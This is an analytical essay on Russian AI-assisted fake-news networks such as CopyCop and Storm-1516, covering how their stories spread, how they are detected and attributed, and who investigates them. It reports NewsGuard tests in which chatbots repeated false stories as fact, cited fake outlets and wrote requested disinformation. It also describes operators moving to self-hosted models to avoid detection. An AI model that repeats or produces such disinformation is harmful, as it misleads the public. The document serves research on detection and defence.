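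Having an archive of filler articles doesn't seem to have determined how far a site's stories spread. DC Weekly's story about the yachts spread far more widely than its story about a murderer from the Azov unit, although the site had the same filler when it ran both. The Harris hit-and-run claim reached millions from a brand-new site.

Most of the stories started on throwaway social media accounts rather than on established fake newspapers. Of the 77 that VIGINUM studied up to March 2025, 45 began on such accounts and at least 18 on CopyCop's sites or accounts. CopyCop's sites nearly always repeated the stories that began elsewhere, but by then many people could watch the video on X without visiting a website. Since July 2025 the operators have often published on imitations of real outlets instead. Because the real outlets already have a reputation, an archive of older articles is less necessary.

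Researchers could test the value of filler more directly by putting the same false story on two copies of a website, one with thousands of ordinary articles and one nearly empty, and letting participants browse before rating the story. They would have to tell participants afterwards that the story was false. Wack and colleagues asked readers about DC Weekly's credibility, but didn't compare it with an empty site.

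If the records from the Matomo server survive, researchers could use them to count how many people who arrived at a staged story then opened the "About" page or another article. If almost everyone left immediately, the filler probably did little to convince them. Researchers could also compare how far VIGINUM's 77 stories spread with the size of each site's archive. That would be weaker evidence, because the operators may have saved their best sites for the stories they considered most promising, or paid more influencers to spread those stories.

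### Chatbots as a second audience

A fake newspaper with no human readers can still reach people if a chatbot uses it as a source. *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) reported the first large test of this, conducted by NewsGuard. NewsGuard gave each of ten chatbots three prompts about each of 19 false stories linked to Dougan's network, for a total of 570. The three prompts were a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the story was true, and a request to write disinformation.

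| Type of reply | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the story as fact | 152 | 27% |
| Repeated it with a warning | 29 | 5% |
| Debunked it | 245 | 43% |
| Gave no answer | 144 | 25% |

NewsGuard added the first two rows together and reported that chatbots had repeated the stories about a third of the time.

Several chatbots gave false answers even to neutral questions. When NewsGuard asked about "Greg Robertson", an invented Secret Service agent who had supposedly found a wiretap at Trump's home, they repeated the story and cited the network's Flagstaff Post and Houston Post. One chatbot wrote that the fake Chicago Chronicle had "a reputation for accuracy". But nearly all the chatbots refuted the yachts story, which real news organisations had debunked many times. The chatbots probably did worst on stories that only the network had covered, because a search would have found little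 else.

The total doesn't show how often an ordinary user would have received a false answer. A third of the prompts, 190 of them, asked for disinformation, and Sadeghi gives only one total for all three kinds of prompt. Some of the 181 repetitions came from neutral questions, but the prompts asking for disinformation could account for most of them, so the rate for neutral questions may have been much lower than a third.

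In one of its requests for disinformation, NewsGuard told the ten chatbots to write a local news article about a whistleblower who had exposed a Ukrainian troll factory, and eight did. A chatbot can do that without having encountered the network's story. Some replies linked to the original article or included details that weren't in the prompt, which is better evidence that the fake sites had reached the chatbots.

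All 19 stories were false and came from one network, so the test also can't show whether chatbots were more likely to rely on a fake newspaper than on any other unreliable source. NewsGuard didn't publish scores for each chatbot, so outsiders can't tell whether a few products were responsible for most of the errors. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem because it licenses its data to AI companies, including Microsoft. It disclosed the Microsoft licence in its report.

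Later results are harder to compare. Lawfare describes NewsGuard's findings since 2024 as consistent. The Odessa Journal, summarising later research by Eva Maitland and Alice Lee, reports that major chatbots repeated Storm-1516's made-up stories as fact and cited its websites, but the summary gives no error rate. The companies have replaced the models that NewsGuard tested in June 2024, so the figure from that test isn't a guide to current chatbots.

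People now ask chatbots about these stories while the stories are still spreading. The security company Alethea collected 3,538 items about a Storm-1516 claim between 27 and 30 October 2025. On the first day, around the time of the earliest posts, users were asking Grok and Perplexity about it on X. How well a chatbot answers at that point could affect how far a false story spreads.

None of these tests measures how many people received a false answer. Only the AI companies can see how often users asked about a story and what the chatbot replied. Their records would also show whether sites written for chatbots, such as the Hanover Institute's, are reaching anyone.

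### Effects on the 2024 elections

VIGINUM counted at least twelve Storm-1516 operations aimed at the American election between April and November 2024. Nobody has shown that any of them changed the result of that election or any other national election that year, though nobody has ruled out an effect.

The Walz video got 5 million views, but that count doesn't show how many came from American voters, how many of those voters believed the video, or how many had already decided whom to support. Linvill and Warren found that the Cartier story spread mostly in online communities already inclined to believe it. If the election stories spread the same way, they would have had few chances to win over Harris's supporters. They might still have made Trump's supporters more eager to vote, or more willing to believe that an election he lost had been stolen.

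Politicians' statements are suggestive but too general to show how many people the sites reached. In April 2024 Mike Turner, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said that some of his colleagues were repeating Russian messages on the House floor, according to VOA. Michael McCaul, the chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Russian propaganda had "infected a good chunk of my party's base". Neither was talking specifically about fake newspapers, and politicians can arrive at the same arguments as Moscow without reading its propaganda.

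To measure a story's effect, researchers would need a platform's records of who saw it and surveys of those people before and after. They would also need a comparison group with similar politics, because people who followed pro-Trump influencers were more likely to see the Walz video and more likely to vote for Trump anyway.

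## What would these methods miss?

We only know about the fake-institution networks that somebody caught, often because their operators made mistakes. DC Weekly's operators left an LLM's comments in their articles and ran the site on the same server as Dougan's personal projects. A team that avoided both mistakes might still be publishing undetected, so we can't tell from the known cases what share of networks investigators find.

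Suppose investigators exposed ten networks in one year. That number would fit any of these totals:

| Total networks | Exposed | Never exposed | Share exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 500 | 10 | 490 | 2% |

The networks that investigators exposed may also differ from the ones they missed. Suppose there were 100 networks, 20 with careless operators and 80 with careful ones, and investigators exposed eight of the careless networks and two of the careful ones. Careless operators would then run 80% of the exposed networks but only 20% of all networks. Someone who studied only the ten exposed networks would wrongly conclude that operators usually make revealing mistakes.

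Researchers could estimate how many networks remain undiscovered the way biologists estimate how many animals they haven't seen, by comparing two separate counts. Suppose one team found eight networks and another found six, with four on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's networks, so its own six would be about half of the total, which gives an estimate of 12. This works only if the teams search independently and every network is equally easy to find. In the Storm-2035 case, OpenAI and Meta each started from another company's findings. Shared leads like these increase the overlap between lists and make the estimate too low. Networks that hide well also make it too low, because both teams tend to miss them.

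Investigators also miss parts of networks they know well. In September 2025 Recorded Future wrote that nobody had reported the vast majority of the at least 200 CopyCop sites it had found that year. The operators registered the 35 American sites on 29 January, and Recorded Future identified them in April. The website of the invented French royalist party dates from August 2024, but Recorded Future linked it to CopyCop only after finding newer sites on the same infrastructure. If the operator had been new, analysts would have had no earlier sites to compare these with.

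A leak can point to an operation that leaves few traces on websites. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* describes internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, that reached researchers at Vanderbilt University. According to the researchers, GoLaxy used AI to create fake personas that adapted their messages to different audiences, allegedly including voters before Taiwan's 2024 election. It had also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. Axios couldn't verify the documents, which were not public, and GoLaxy denied the claims. Even if the documents are genuine, a profile of a politician doesn't show that anyone tried to influence that person.

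### How CopyCop changed after exposure

Within weeks of Recorded Future's first report in May 2024, CopyCop's operators had moved most sites to American servers and dropped Matomo. By late June, Recorded Future also found fewer traces of AI in the articles and took this as a sign that the operators were trying to hide their use of LLMs. The operators may have started deleting the model's comments, or the model may have left fewer of them.

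Other signs of automation remained. More than 250 articles on 58 of the sites had headlines that included "Special Report" and a two-digit number, and different sites gave the same story different numbers. Recorded Future thinks an LLM produced these labels. Most of the new sites also listed exactly ten invented journalists, and four listed exactly twenty. Many of the journalists' biographies used stock phrases such as "is an accomplished journalist".

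By 2025 the operators were very likely running open-weight models on their own servers. This removed an important kind of evidence, the provider records that OpenAI had used to connect Storm-2035's websites to its fake voters. AI companies also couldn't stop the work by closing an account.

Exposure may not have caused this change. Dougan was already having trouble with Western AI services in the spring of 2024, and in January 2025 he complained that their models were biased against Russia. CopyCop had also avoided Western providers before anyone exposed the wider network. Recorded Future (2024) noted that CopyCop's use of Matomo fitted a broader move away from services such as Google Analytics, which sanctioned organisations struggle to use undetected.

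An operator doesn't need a large computer centre to do this. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested four small models on ordinary hardware. Each model replied to 180 Reddit discussions in the voices of eight invented people, from far left to far right, answering the original post and then a counter-argument. The four models wrote 11,520 replies in total. The description of the invented person affected the results more than the choice of model did. But a version of one of the four tested models did all the scoring, and Olejnik didn't measure whether the replies would persuade anyone.

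AI companies can still use their records to identify people who use hosted models. In August 2026, OpenAI banned the Russian accounts that had promoted the invented Burke Institute, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026). But if the more careful operators switch to running models on their own servers, the cases AI companies publish will become less typical of influence operations as a whole.

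Researchers could still see how CopyCop published and promoted its articles even though it ran its own models. In 2025 nearly all of the 35 American sites were almost certainly on one rented server behind Cloudflare, together with the Swahili page of Truefact, the invented fact-checking service. The operators had used at least 43 throwaway email addresses to register groups of French sites. Recorded Future also kept seeing the same social media accounts promote the network's stories. Two of them once shared reports from the Foundation to Battle Injustice in identically worded posts less than 20 minutes apart.

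Prompt leaks also continued. Much of the other evidence about the private models came from what Dougan said and showed in public, so a more discreet operator would have left investigators with much less to work with.

### Detecting accounts by their behaviour

If an LLM can vary the wording of every post, an account's behaviour may reveal more than its text. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) tested this in *Beyond Content*, using Reddit records from 2015 to 2018. Reddit had named 944 accounts as suspicious because of links to the IRA, the St Petersburg troll factory. Only 147 had any visible activity, and 99 had enough for the study. The researchers compared those 99 with 11,965 ordinary accounts.

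They treated each account's history as a series of situations and choices. For instance, after someone replies to a user, that user can answer, comment elsewhere, start a new discussion or wait. An account's "behavioural policy" is how often it makes each choice in each situation. They then trained a program to tell the IRA accounts' policies from those of ordinary users, without using the content of their posts.

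The IRA accounts mostly broadcast their views. Fifty of them mainly started discussions, 31 mainly commented on other people's opening posts, and both groups rarely replied to comments. The other 18 behaved more like ordinary users. About 25 per cent of the IRA accounts' actions came within a minute of the previous one, compared with 13 per cent for ordinary accounts.

| Actions available to the program | Best score from behaviour | Score from text |
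|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 91.4 | 74.2 |
| First 50 | 94.4 | 89.7 |
| Full history | 94.9 | 91.2 |

Behaviour was most useful when the program had data on only a few actions, which is when a platform could still limit the damage. With a full history, behaviour's advantage over text was under four points.

The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two groups of accounts. Ordinary accounts were so numerous that almost any good program would score nearly 100 on that group. If the test covered all 12,064 accounts, an average of 94.9 implies a score of about 90 on the IRA accounts. The program could have reached that by finding 89 of the 99 IRA accounts and wrongly flagging about ten ordinary users.

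The study's error rate is impressively low, but troll accounts are usually much rarer than they were in its data. At the same error rate, about 8,400 accounts would be wrongly flagged on a site with 10 million ordinary users. If the site also had 100 troll accounts, about 99 per cent of the flagged accounts would be innocent. Schneider and colleagues sensibly recommend combining behaviour with text and sending uncertain cases to human analysts.

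The selection problem also affects this study, because the program was trained on accounts that Reddit had already flagged. It consistently classified three of these as ordinary users. Schneider and colleagues found no clear sign of state influence in the three accounts' posts. They suggest that Reddit may have flagged the accounts by mistake or relied on private data such as IP addresses, or that IRA staff used them for genuine conversations. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the program or Reddit misclassified these accounts.

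All the accounts also date from before ChatGPT. IRA employees may have replied so rarely because conversation takes time, which is much less of a constraint for an LLM. The method needs a history of choices on a social platform, so it could help find accounts that promote a fake newspaper, but not the newspaper itself.

Olejnik suggests that an overly consistent personality may be another behavioural clue that an account is run by AI. The experiment didn't compare the models with real people, though, and some people also make much the same points in every argument.

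### A simulated influence campaign

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated social network in which LLMs play both the public and the people trying to influence it. The main experiments had 10,000 simulated citizens. In half of the runs, the researchers added 1,000 campaign accounts and a hidden manager that privately guided them. The campaign went through ten phases, including laundering, in which the accounts relayed and cited the campaign's existing posts.

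When a simulated citizen saw a relevant post, an LLM judged how persuasive it was and which opinion it supported. A formula then multiplied the persuasiveness by the citizen's trust in the source and several other factors, and moved the citizen's opinion on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers calculated the campaign's effect by subtraction:

effect = change with the campaign − change without it

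In one experiment, across 13 pairs of simulated runs, the campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336 points relative to runs without it. In another, it raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by about 0.13 points each. These results depend heavily on the formula, and one campaign account for every ten citizens is an extreme ratio. Olejnik and colleagues state that the results don't estimate real-world persuasion. Their simulation with 100,000 citizens and 10,000 campaign accounts was a test of the software's capacity.

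IO Factory's published results concern exposure and opinion, not detection accuracy, but it could help with the selection problem. Its users know which accounts belong to the campaign, so they could run a detection program on the simulated posts and count how many accounts it missed, which nobody can do for a real platform. However, a program that worked well on these simulated accounts might do worse on accounts run by people or by a different model.

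### False and overconfident attribution

Investigators can also assign a site to a network it doesn't belong to. Recorded Future rated both the French royalist party and the Alberta separatist website as "likely" connected to CopyCop. Under the American intelligence standard it follows, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. If analysts judged those odds correctly, about 20 to 45 per cent of the sites with that rating would not belong to the network.

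Wrongly attributing a genuine political site to CopyCop could do real harm, because France has genuine royalists and Alberta has genuine separatists. Recorded Future linked a royalist site to CopyCop mainly through shared infrastructure. Unlike CopyCop's usual sites, it didn't run on WordPress or publish AI-generated articles. CopyCop now rents servers from large commercial companies that sell to anyone, so the number of unrelated customers sharing an address matters more than before.

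Tactics are even easier to share. The television-style videos on CopyCop's French sites resemble those of Doppelganger and Operation Overload, another Russian campaign. This resemblance doesn't show which team made a video, or even that the team was Russian. Similar promotion is also ambiguous. In May 2024, a pro-Russian Telegram channel for Scandinavia and the activist Simeon Boikov shared the same false story with the slogan "Down with Macron!" Recorded Future judged that they had probably coordinated, but either could have copied the other.

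A claim can also be stated more confidently as it passes from one publication to the next. In September 2025 Recorded Future judged that Dougan "very likely" ran the new sites with support from the GRU. The Register, a technology news site, reported the findings, and Euromaidan Press summarised that report in an article titled *The Register*. The summary describes the network as "backed by Russia's military intelligence agency". A reader who found all three might count them as separate sources, although they share one set of findings and the last omits "very likely".

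Recorded Future's 2025 report lists Clemson, VIGINUM, NewsGuard, Microsoft and others as broadly supporting its earlier conclusions, but their attributions were not fully independent.

Security companies have an interest in finding threats. In a June 2024 report, Recorded Future advised news organisations and other defenders to use its own products against CopyCop. This doesn't make its technical findings wrong, and the company admitted in the same report that hardly anyone was sharing the AI-written articles. Governments may also want to blame a rival or avoid blaming one. Readers can therefore put more trust in evidence that outsiders can check than in a company's or government's statement of confidence.

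### A later check on the CopyCop attribution

The hack of Dougan's devices in November 2026 gave outsiders a rare chance to compare an attribution with internal records. According to Hock, the man known as Yury Khoroshevsky regularly sent Dougan proof of payments for running the fake websites in 2022 and 2023. That supports *The Washington Post*'s account and contradicts Dougan's statement that nobody sent him money. Lyndell writes that Dougan earned almost nothing from his work, which could also be true if the money mostly covered the websites' costs.

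The messages contain at least one specific instruction. On 19 May 2022, Khoroshevsky asked Dougan to post two links to stories about supposedly sinister American-backed laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia on his Telegram channel, and Dougan did so immediately. This is better evidence that Dougan was taking direction than a shared political aim would be, although it concerns his Telegram channel and not a CopyCop site.

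The leak adds less evidence about which agency Khoroshevsky worked for. Hock relies on earlier media reports to place Khoroshevsky in GRU Unit 29155, so the article doesn't independently confirm his membership. Bernhard explains that an anonymous person gave CORRECTIV access to the leaked data and said it was incomplete. The journalists checked samples, and one person confirmed having sent Dougan an email that appears in the data. If the intelligence service that supplied the *Post*'s documents was also behind the hack, the two collections would have a common origin.

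Researchers had studied the group's websites for three years before the leak, but Bernhard writes that its methods and connections had remained largely invisible until then.

### Who investigates now?

In 2024, American agencies exposed the Bucks County ballot video within about a day. Axios reports that in 2025 the FBI, the State Department and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence operations. Those exchanges mattered because no single company sees a whole network.

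After the cuts, the FBI still had the legal power to demand records, which it had used to build the detailed case against Doppelganger. But that power helps only if somebody opens an investigation, and the loss of contacts with companies makes early warnings less likely.

Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told reporters in 2025 that the private sector would have to help fill the gap. Companies can do some of this work, but they choose which customers to serve and what to publish. Social media platforms have also reduced their safety teams, though an investigator at Alethea, a company that sells disinformation detection, told Axios that pressure from European regulators might lead the platforms to rebuild them. Academic researchers can't easily replace the companies, because platforms have restricted access to the data needed for studies like the one by Schneider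 and colleagues.

In Europe, journalists have sometimes moved faster than governments. CORRECTIV exposed Storm-1516's German websites in January 2025, a month before the federal election. The German government summoned the Russian ambassador over the interference in December, almost ten months after the vote and too late to help voters. Governments may need longer because a formal accusation has diplomatic consequences.

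By late 2026, AI companies, European agencies, universities, journalists and commercial trackers were still finding influence operations, including the false stories about three Democratic Senate candidates that YAC News described shortly before the American midterm elections. But the most complete information about CopyCop's inner workings had come from hackers, and investigators can't count on getting similar material in the next case.

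Counts of new fakes are hard to interpret. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russia's use of real news organisations' names rose by 850 per cent in a year, but that could mean a rise from 2 cases to 19 or from 20 to 190. The figure also depends on how thoroughly NewsGuard searched in each period. A steady count can hide an increase. If the number of networks doubled from 20 to 40 while the share that investigators found fell from 50 to 25 per cent, they would still expose ten a year.
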